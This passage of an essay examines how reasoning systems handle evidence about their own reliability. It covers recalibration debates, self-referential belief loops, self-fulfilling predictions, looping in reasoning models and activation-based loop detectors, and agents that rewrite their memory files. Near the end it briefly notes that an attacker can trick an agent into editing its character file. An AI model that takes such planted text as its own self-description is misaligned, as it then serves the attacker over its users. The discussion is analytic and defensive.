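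The rule departs from the usual picture of a Bayesian reasoner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, A. P. Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who revises its probabilities because of a finite record of poor calibration is incoherent, however bad the record. A coherent forecaster therefore has to treat 400 unexpected errors as bad luck. Roush avoids this by letting the reasoner have probabilities about its own reliability, so the errors can count as evidence that it reasons badly. A logical inductor would eventually correct the same pattern of errors, because traders could exploit it.

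One can measure the benefit by scoring each probability by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that lower scores are better. Over many answers with this record, a system that keeps its probability at 0.95 averages

0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36

If it moves to 0.6 each time, it averages

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

### When the reasoning was right

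Now suppose that the new derivation is correct, so the system's data do entail its answer. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would then make the system less confident in a conclusion it had proved. Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that this is irrational. He works with belief, disbelief and suspended judgement rather than probabilities, but his argument also counts against the recalibration rule.

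Titelbaum starts from the principle that it is irrational to hold a belief while also believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose the evidence requires someone to believe φ, but also permits them to believe that believing φ is irrational. If they form that second belief without believing φ, they lack a belief that their evidence requires, and if they form it while believing φ, they hold a belief that they consider irrational. Neither is permissible, so the evidence can't permit them to believe that believing φ is irrational.

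He generalizes this to what he calls the Fixed Point Thesis: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." The thesis covers only truths one can know without observation, such as what a given set of data entails. A person who is wrong about what data they have, or about whether they slept, is not necessarily irrational.

Titelbaum applies the Fixed Point Thesis to Greg and Ben, who are equally good at arithmetic and work on the same problem. Greg gets it right and Ben makes a mistake. Many philosophers think both should suspend judgement when they compare answers, but Titelbaum thinks Greg should keep his. He argues that if Greg should suspend judgement when one equal disagrees, then he should accept the wrong answer when a thousand better mathematicians insist on it, and believe that his data had required it from the start. By the thesis, that belief would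 be irrational. Since the cases differ only in degree, Titelbaum concludes that Greg shouldn't change his mind when Ben disagrees either.

Titelbaum admits that it "feels preposterous" for Greg to hold out against a thousand experts, and says that his replies apply equally to people whose thinking may have been impaired by lack of oxygen. He thinks our intuition overgeneralizes from ordinary testimony, which usually deserves belief. Someone could also question the step from a thousand experts to one. They could hold that disagreement may lower Greg's confidence, perhaps until he suspends judgement, but can never make the opposite answer rational. Titelbaum allows that the experts might make Greg's belief less justified.

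An obvious worry is that Greg can't tell he is the one who got it right. Titelbaum replies that his view applies only to people who reasoned correctly, and that other rules determine whether they did. This is a fair reply if the aim is to evaluate a reasoner's beliefs, which is how Titelbaum describes his project. But an engineer can't program a system to keep its probability at 0.95 only when its derivation is valid unless the system can detect which derivations are valid. Without that ability, a system that tried to follow this rule would keep its bad answers too, and would score about 0.36.

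Miriam Schoenfield's *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018) makes a similar distinction between how accurate a reasoner would be if it succeeded in conforming to a plan and how accurate it would be if it adopted the plan but might carry it out badly. The best plan by the first measure ignores higher-order evidence, while the best plan by the second takes it into account. The second measure is the relevant one for someone building a system that makes mistakes.

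### Views in between

Some philosophers separate a system's confidence in an answer from its beliefs about whether that confidence is justified. On what Titelbaum calls the mismatch view, the system would keep its probability at 0.95 while believing that 0.95 is probably too high. This takes account of both the derivation and the records, but the system still has to decide which belief to act on. If it acts on the 0.95, its belief about its own unreliability has no effect on what it does. If it acts as though the probability were only 0.6, it has in effect recalibrated.

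Others think the system faces two standards it can't satisfy together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* raises this possibility for Aisha, whose reasoning supports a conclusion but who has reason to think she is short of oxygen. One standard may require her to accept the conclusion and another to suspend judgement. Christensen has argued that some disagreements between equals are dilemmas of this kind, and Titelbaum accepts that they could be. A designer would still have to choose which standard the system should violate. Titelbaum regards this as a different task from finding a response with no flaws.

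Han van Wietmarschen offers a way to reduce the conflict. On his view, as Titelbaum reports it, Greg's evidence still supports the right answer after he learns of Ben's answer, but Greg may no longer be able to believe it justifiably. Similarly, the data may fully support the system's answer even though the system can't rely on its own reading of the data. The 0.95 would then measure how strongly the data support the answer, while the 0.6 would measure how confident the system can justifiably be, and the system should use 0.6 when it acts.

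Thomas Kelly's total evidence view counts both the original evidence and the evidence about reliability. One way to apply it to the system is to start with the 60% from the records and then look for further evidence about this particular derivation. Suppose a separate proof checker passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the new answer passes, its probability rises to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87

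If the system merely rereads its derivation and approves it, as it approved the 400 wrong ones, the probability stays at 0.6.

### Doubting the records

The records may also be wrong, especially if the system that made the mistakes also kept the records. If the system should check its records before relying on them, it seems it should check that check too. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that someone who kept doubting their own judgement in this way would lose a little confidence at each step and end up with none.

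The arithmetic needn't work out that way. Suppose the system is 80% sure that its records are accurate, and would keep its probability at 0.95 if they weren't. Its probability for the answer is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67

Now suppose the system doubts the 80% and thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. These average 80%, so its answer stays at 0.67. If it finds evidence that lowers the figure to 70%, its answer rises to about 0.71. The answer will stay between 0.6 and 0.95 however many further levels of doubt it adds. Roush also claims that her framework gives a principled way to know when to stop second-guessing oneself. It seems reasonable to stop when the system has no further evidence about its reliability, because unsupported doubt gives it no reason to move the average in either direction.

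The total evidence view faces the same regress, and its defenders can give the same reply. On the mismatch view, the regress affects only the system's beliefs about itself, not its answer. Titelbaum stops the regress sooner because he thinks no evidence can make it rational to believe a falsehood about what rationality requires.

He also argues that rules of deference can undermine themselves. Suppose a rule requires people to believe whatever an authority tells them, and an authority tells them that it is irrational to believe testimony. If they follow the rule, they hold a belief they consider irrational. One could add an exception to the rule for testimony that contradicts it, and similar exceptions to the rules for perception and logical inference. But suppose the authority says, "Either it is irrational to believe testimony, or you have no hands." The listeners can see their hands, so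 they infer that it is irrational to believe testimony. No single rule required them to believe something that contradicted that rule, but together the rules still led them to a belief that contradicts the rule about testimony.

Titelbaum concludes that every such rule needs an exception for all falsehoods about what rationality requires. A program could apply this exception only if it already had a correct account of those requirements. A designer could more easily limit the recalibration rule so that the system adjusts its answers about bridges and diseases, while its developers make decisions about the rule itself. The rule might still be bad, and the developers would have to look for evidence of that themselves.

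### Keeping good evidence

A system that always adopts the overall success rate in its records may also discard useful information. Suppose half of the 1,000 earlier derivations were short and half were long, and 90% of the short ones were right but only 30% of the long ones. The overall rate is 60%, but if the new derivation is short, the system should give its answer a probability of about 0.9, because 0.6 would ignore the derivation's length.

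The system can still follow Roush's rule and avoid this mistake if it applies the rule to short derivations separately. It could divide the records further by subject, data source or method. But each division leaves fewer cases in each group, and three correct derivations out of five are much weaker evidence than 600 out of 1,000, though both are 60%.

A system can allow for this by giving small samples less weight. Suppose it starts by trusting its 0.95 judgements as if it had already seen 19 out of 20 turn out right. After three right answers out of five, its estimate becomes 22/25, or 0.88. After 600 out of 1,000, it becomes 619/1,020, or about 0.61, which is close to the observed rate of 0.60. The system's initial trust in itself affects the estimate less as the record grows.

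On Titelbaum's view, a good derivation keeps its force, but the 400 errors cannot overturn a conclusion that the system reached correctly. The mismatch view also keeps the derivation's full force, but leaves the records unused. Combining the records with independent checks of the new derivation loses less than either view. However, the system must know how reliable those checks are, which it can learn only by comparing more of its answers with the truth.

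## What loops can self-examination cause, and how are they stopped?

A system that revises its beliefs only by consulting those beliefs, without comparing its answers with the truth, gets no information from outside its own reasoning. Each revision can then be a reason for another. Some of the resulting loops never end, and others end in beliefs that are stable but unsupported.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

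Suppose a designer gives the blocks robot an inference rule for positive introspection: whenever the store contains φ, add Bφ ("I believe φ"). From "The dotted block is on the black block", the robot infers that it believes this, then that it believes that it believes it, and so on without end. If it applies the rule to its whole store at every step, a store of 1,000 sentences grows by 1,000 sentences each time, and none of the new sentences adds information about the blocks. A similar rule for negative introspection would be worse, because there are infinitely many sentences that the robot doesn't believe.

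The designer could stop this infinite regress by forbidding more than two or three Bs in a row, but the robot would then fail at any problem that needs more levels, such as the muddy children puzzle with enough children.

A reasoner could instead work out its beliefs about itself only when it needs them. Goldberg and Perlis do this in *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications*, using a new version of active logic, in which every step of inference takes time. Their program checks whether it believes a sentence by searching its store of beliefs, which is always finite. One of its rules can use the result without storing it, so checking a belief needn't create another one. If a rule does store the result, the new sentence appears one step later, so building ten levels of beliefs about beliefs takes at least ten steps.

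The answer covers only explicit beliefs, so the program can correctly report that it doesn't yet believe something that follows from its store.

### Beliefs that support themselves

Let p be "The tunnel is open", and suppose a robot has only one premise about the tunnel:

Bp → p

In words, if the robot believes that the tunnel is open, it is open. A designer might add this to express confidence in the robot's judgement. Moore's equation, which determines what an ideal agent may believe given its premises, then has two solutions:

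- If the robot does not believe p, it believes ¬Bp. The premise implies nothing further, so the robot still has no reason to believe p.
- If the robot believes p, it also believes Bp. Together with the premise, this implies p.

In both cases the robot is right about what it believes, so better introspection wouldn't help it choose. It also has no evidence about the tunnel to help it choose.

Records of reasons, like those in Doyle's SEAN, solve this problem. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) had already described a system that kept them. A truth maintenance system believes a sentence only if it can trace it back to its premises without going in a circle. Tracing p leads to Bp (the sentence that the system believes p), and tracing Bp leads back to p, so the system doesn't believe p. The records take up memory, and the system loses any useful belief that would have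 been true only because the system held it.

Records don't help when two beliefs each depend on the absence of the other. Doyle (1982), in *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions*, writes rules in the form "A without B gives C", meaning that if A holds and B does not, the system should adopt C. One rule makes the system assume that a Republican is not a pacifist unless it believes otherwise, and another makes it assume that a Quaker is a pacifist unless it believes otherwise. If someone is both, the system can reach either conclusion, and each blocks the other. Tracing the reasons for either conclusion doesn't reveal a circle. Doyle would let such a conflict stand unless the system has a preference that ranks the two rules.

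### Beliefs that cannot settle

Now suppose a program inspects machines, and its designer wants to prevent complacency. Let p be "This machine has a fault". The designer adds the premise that if the program hasn't found a fault, it must have missed one:

¬Bp → p

If the program doesn't believe p, it believes ¬Bp, which implies p. If it does believe p, nothing supports that belief, because the premise applies only when the belief is missing. Moore's equation therefore has no solution. A program that withdraws a conclusion whenever the reason for it disappears will go round in a loop:

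1. It finds no p in its store and records ¬Bp.
2. From ¬Bp, it infers p.
3. It finds p in its store and withdraws ¬Bp.
4. It has lost its only reason for p, so it withdraws p and returns to step 1.

The sentence p is an ordinary claim about a machine, which a mechanic could check by opening the cover, so p itself isn't paradoxical. The loop comes from a rule that draws a conclusion from the absence of a belief and, in doing so, adds that belief.

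The Republican and Quaker rules form a circle of two, which allows two stable sets of beliefs. Such rules can also form longer circles. Suppose a program believes a if it doesn't believe b, believes b if it doesn't believe c, and believes c if it doesn't believe a. If it believes a, it has no reason to believe c, so it must believe b, which removes its reason for a. If it doesn't believe a, it must believe c, so it has no reason to believe b and must therefore believe a. A circle with an odd number of these rules never has a stable set of beliefs unless something outside the circle settles one of the beliefs. Each rule can look harmless by itself, so a designer has to check how the rules combine.

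Active logic can stop the oscillation by attaching times to beliefs. Suppose p is "the machine has a fault", and the inspection program doesn't find p in its store at step 5. At step 6 it adds p, along with the record "At step 5, I did not believe p." This record stays true, so the program never has to withdraw it. But the designer's rule is no more sensible than before, since the program goes on believing that the machine has a fault merely because it once didn't believe this.

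They are more useful when the program can also correct its rules. In an example from Goldberg and Perlis, an agent believes that mollusks have shells, that cephalopods are mollusks, and that cephalopods have no shells. It learns that X is a mollusk and infers that X has a shell, but then learns that X is a cephalopod and infers that it has none. Active logic carries neither conclusion forward, and the agent records that the two conflicted at that step. It can then work out that its earlier conclusion was wrong and treat "mollusks have shells" as a rule with exceptions.

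### Predictions that make themselves true

A belief can also change the fact that it is about. Suppose a planning program is deciding whether three robots can lift a beam, which takes at least two of them. Each robot reads the planner's confidence, p, and independently joins in with probability p. The chance that exactly two join is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three join is p³. Adding these gives the chance of success:

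f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

A prediction is accurate if f(p) = p, which is true when p is 0, 1/2 or 1. If the planner is certain of failure, no robot joins and the lift fails. If it is certain of success, they all join and the lift succeeds.

Suppose the planner starts with a confidence of 0.6. It observes that lifts succeed 64.8% of the time and raises its confidence to 0.648. The robots then join more often, so the success rate rises again. The table shows the results for different starting points.

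| Starting confidence | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.522 | 0.534 | 0.550 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 |

Near 0.5, each update multiplies the distance from 0.5 by about 1.5, so even the slightest error sends the planner towards 0 or 1. Near 1, errors shrink quickly. For example, one update takes the planner from 0.99 to 0.9997.

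At every update in the table, the planner honestly tries to match its estimate to the record, yet a planner that starts at 0.4 ends up certain of failure and one that starts at 0.6 ends up certain of success. Both are then perfectly calibrated, and their records wouldn't show that the same robots could have produced the opposite result.

Other predictions are self-defeating. Suppose a planner tells robots that a corridor has probability p of being clear, and they crowd into it when p is high, so that the true probability is 1 − p. A planner that starts at 0.6 and adopts each observed rate as its next prediction will alternate between 0.6 and 0.4. If it moved only halfway towards each observed rate, it would reach 0.5 and stay there. But smaller updates would still take the beam planner to the same certainties, only more slowly.

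### Choosing which prediction to make true

*FixDT* (Demski, 2023) describes a decision theory for agents whose beliefs affect the world. The name, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant, stands for "fixed-point decision theory". The agent starts with an account of what would happen for each set of probabilities it might adopt, like f in the beam example. It may adopt only probabilities that this account maps to themselves, and it chooses the ones with the best expected outcome. The beam planner could therefore move straight from 0.4 to 1 instead of following the record down to 0.

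Demski extends this to ordinary actions. An engineer could connect a robot's motor to the probability the robot assigns to the motor turning on. The robot would then turn the motor on by predicting that it will turn on. The engineer wouldn't need to give the robot a list of possible actions, because an action would be something in the world that responds to the robot's beliefs.

The robot has to learn how the world responds, but it sees results only for the predictions it makes. Suppose the beam planner's stated confidence is 0 and it considers two hypotheses. One is the true function f, and the other is that the real chance of success is always half the stated confidence. Both hypotheses predict certain failure at 0, so no failed lift can count against the false one. Wyeth's swimmer, who never jumps in and so never learns that it would have swum, has much the same problem.

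Demski suspects that an agent can learn about a fixed point only if nearby predictions lead towards it, as they lead towards 0 and 1 in the beam example. If so, an agent could learn about a terrible fixed point but not about an excellent one that nearby predictions lead away from. If an engineer reversed the motor's response so that predictions moved towards 50% instead of away from it, the robot would find it hard to learn to turn the motor reliably on or off.

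In another of Demski's examples, a news network forecasts bank runs, and its reports frighten depositors. About 5% more runs occur than it forecasts, so its honest reporters raise the next forecast, which causes still more runs. The network's executives tell them to reduce every forecast by 10%. Demski objects that the reduced numbers are no longer real probabilities, and that viewers may notice the reduction and correct for it. He also leaves open what an agent should do if the world responds to its account of how the world responds, which would start another endless ascent.

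### Reasoning models that repeat themselves

Language models that reason at length before answering can get stuck repeating text they have already written. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured this using 700 problems likely to cause loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. They distinguished loops of repeated digits from loops of repeated statements.

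| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 without it | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Digit loops are about equally common in models with and without training in long reasoning, so they probably have little to do with self-examination. Statement loops are much more common in the open reasoning models. The rates are high partly because Duan and colleagues chose problems that cause loops and told the models not to skip any steps. On a 2025 mathematics contest, no model looped on more than 10% of problems. Newer models may also loop less often.

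Statement loops often begin when a model gets stuck and keeps saying it will try again. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become unusually common just before the repetition, and the model's attention concentrates on them. The model first repeats the same ideas in different words, then repeats itself word for word. Once the recent text is repetitive, the model attends mainly to it, which makes further repetition more likely. This is good evidence that reflective phrases accompany loops but weaker evidence that they cause them, since a stuck model would probably write "Wait" more often anyway.

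*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces loops to errors in what a model learned. The paper counts a response as looping if it contains the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. On problems from a high-school mathematics contest, when tokens were chosen with little or no randomness, a small Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a larger one in 37%. OpenThinker3, a small model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, looped in 30%, while the larger model looped in only 4%. If OpenThinker3 had learned perfectly, it would have looped no more often than the model it imitated.

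Duan and colleagues found no clear relation between looping and a model's size. Looping fell from 62% to 50% as size increased among the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but it did not fall with size among the Qwen3 models. Size may therefore matter only among models with similar training.

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that learning errors cause loops. In an artificial task, they trained small networks to find the right path through a graph with five branches. The training examples took the right branch 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. A network that hasn't learned which branch is right divides the 70% among all five, so each gets 14%, while going back still gets 30%. If the network always takes the most likely step, it goes back every time.

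A model can also make the same mistake each time it restarts. In one trace, OpenThinker3 was counting arrangements of digits divisible by 22. It repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and restarted its analysis. It had detected a problem, but each new attempt reused the step that caused the problem.

Choosing tokens more randomly makes loops rarer. Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap, because the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher model. Another option is to let a different model take over. On one problem, the researchers gave the teacher OpenThinker3's reasoning from just before its final loop, and the teacher made substantial progress.

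### Detecting a loop before it starts

EPILOG's check for repeated subgoals would miss the early stage of a statement loop, when the wording still varies. Duan and colleagues therefore built a detector that reads the model's activations. After each sentence, a simple classifier gives a score, x, that is higher when the activations resemble those in a loop. The detector keeps a running total, S:

new S = max(0, old S + x − r)

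Here r is the average score during normal reasoning. If r is 0.2, a single sentence that scores 0.7 raises the total from 0 to 0.5, and ordinary sentences that score 0.1 gradually bring it back to 0. Five sentences in a row that score 0.7 raise it to 2.5. The detector raises an alarm if the total stays above a limit for several sentences.

Across eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the repetition began, usually about 40 sentences ahead. It also gave false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal runs. Letting a single high total trigger it caught more loops but raised the false alarm rate to between 40% and 62%.

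Duan and colleagues describe their detector's false-alarm rate as low, but half of their test runs contained loops. If loops were rare, most alarms would be false, as with a model's reports of its own internal faults. If 20 of 1,000 runs contained loops, the detector would catch about 15 of them and also flag nearly 300 normal runs. Stopping every flagged run would waste far more good reasoning than it saved, so the detector would be better suited to triggering a milder response, such as asking another model to look at the reasoning so far.

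### Reopening settled answers

A model can also return to a settled question without repeating itself word for word. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models produced between 41% and 52% of their tokens after first reaching their final answer. Some of those tokens may still have been needed, because further checks could have changed the answer.

The individual cases in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) look more clearly wasteful. On an easy problem, DeepSeek-R1 reached its conclusion in the first of 86 steps. It used the rest deriving the conclusion again in other ways and considering whether "log" meant the natural or base-10 logarithm. On a problem about seating people in a circle, it used 140 further steps recounting, testing a smaller case and writing that it would check again. The same model wasted few of the 45 steps it used on a harder problem,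 so a long response isn't necessarily a loop.

Missing information can have the same effect. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often detect early that a question lacks a necessary premise, but then keep guessing what the user meant. The blocks robot did better with the striped block because it acted on its belief that it didn't know something and asked a question.

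*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) found that, on most tasks, fewer than 30% of models' checks on their own work identified an earlier error. That figure may understate how well the checks work, since a check on correct work has no error to find. A designer would also need to know how many errors the checks missed.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 attempts by a small model at contest problems and found cycles of reflection that seemed to lead it towards wrong answers. The paper aims to discourage reflection that leads to wrong answers while keeping reflection that fixes mistakes, rather than simply limiting length.

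*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) separates rechecking a result from rethinking the approach, and argues that a model should use experience to decide when a recheck is worthwhile. This seems right for the seating problem, where DeepSeek-R1 would have needed a reason to expect a different result before counting again. But experience can mislead a model on unfamiliar problems, which may need checking the most.

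### Agents that rewrite their own descriptions

Some agents carry their self-descriptions from one session to the next. OpenClaw, a framework released in November 2025 for language-model agents, keeps these descriptions in text files. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character, and another, MEMORY.md, summarises its history. The agent reads them at the start of each session and can edit them.

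Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, calls a system autoreflective if it recognizes that it operates in an environment, describes some of its own design or limits, draws conclusions about its state from that description, acts on those conclusions, and takes in the results. The definition does not mention consciousness. A thermometer that read 45°C would be autoreflective if it recognized that this reading made no sense on a snowy night, concluded that something was heating the room, and activated a fireproof cover, but not if it merely reported the temperature.

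Lewis looked for these abilities in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the first twelve days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. People could pose as agents there, so she used the timing of posts to identify real agents. An agent called Dominus, for example, posted a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. It also wrote about its memory file and about losing its memory between sessions. Lewis argues that agents' posts about Moltbook could not have come from training data, because the models' training ended before the site existed.

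This is good evidence that the agents used information about their own situation. It doesn't show how well they reasoned about it, since an agent can repeat a sentence from its file without inferring anything. OpenClaw's standard files also encourage self-description. The character file begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone."

An agent that reads and rewrites its own description can get into the same loops as the tunnel robot and the beam planner. Suppose it reads in its memory file that it is bad at arithmetic. It passes every calculation to another program, so it never finds out whether it could have done one correctly, and it leaves the sentence in the file. Summarising can make this worse. If "I misread two labels when the camera was dirty" becomes "I misread labels", later sessions can't tell when the warning applies.

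Other agents and attackers can also influence the loop. When an agent called DuckBot wrote that a day on Moltbook had exhausted it, Dominus replied that it had just had the same experience. Lewis notes that an agent's posts about itself become part of the text that shapes its next output, and that other agents' replies reinforce those posts. An attacker can trick an agent into editing its character file, so that the agent reads the attacker's words as a description of itself every time it starts up.

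One safeguard is to record where each sentence in the file came from. Lewis found agents on Moltbook proposing to authenticate memories with a method adapted from Islamic scholarship, which judges a report about Muhammad partly by the chain of people who passed it on. Such a chain could show that a sentence came from a web page, but a sentence the agent wrote itself could still be wrong.

In *Regimes*, Nakajima (2026) proposes a stricter process for agents that modify themselves. The agent's history should include its failures, its diagnoses and each decision to keep or discard a change, and each change has to pass tests that the agent didn't use to develop it. For example, an agent that thinks it is bad at arithmetic would have to do some arithmetic problems.

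### What each remedy gives up

No single remedy works for every loop, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | Loops it can stop | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on levels or steps | Endless ascent, and any loop that runs too long | Problems that need one more level or step |
| Time-stamped beliefs | Oscillation | Belief in every consequence of one's beliefs, and sometimes the withdrawal of a conclusion that has lost its support |
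| Loop detector | Repetition | Good reasoning that a false alarm interrupts |
| Record of reasons | Self-support | Memory, and useful beliefs that are true only because the system holds them |
| Outside evidence | Self-support, and reopening settled answers | The time and access needed to get it |

Lewis describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Luciano Floridi that shows why a reasoner may need outside evidence. A person takes one of two pills that feel the same. One does nothing, and the other removes the ability to speak. The person can't tell by introspection which pill it was, but can find out at once by trying to speak.

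Outside evidence can also make further reflection unnecessary. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) tested an agent that set up engineering simulations, ran them and used the results to fix its mistakes. The agent succeeded on 106 of 110 tasks, both with and without an instruction to reflect on its files before running a simulation. The paper suggests that the model was already reflecting without being told to. But the agent failed only four tasks without the instruction, so the test could hardly have detected a small benefit from adding it.

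Ordinary outside evidence doesn't solve the beam planner's problem, because when the planner is certain of failure, the lifts fail and every new result confirms its prediction. It would have to announce a different confidence and see what happened. At 0.7, the lifts would succeed about 78% of the time, so ten attempts would probably be enough to show that its earlier pessimism had caused the failures. But the experiment could be dangerous if a failed lift dropped the beam. The designer could instead hide the planner's confidence from the robots. Its predictions would then no longer affect the lifts, but the robots couldn't use them to decide when to stay clear.
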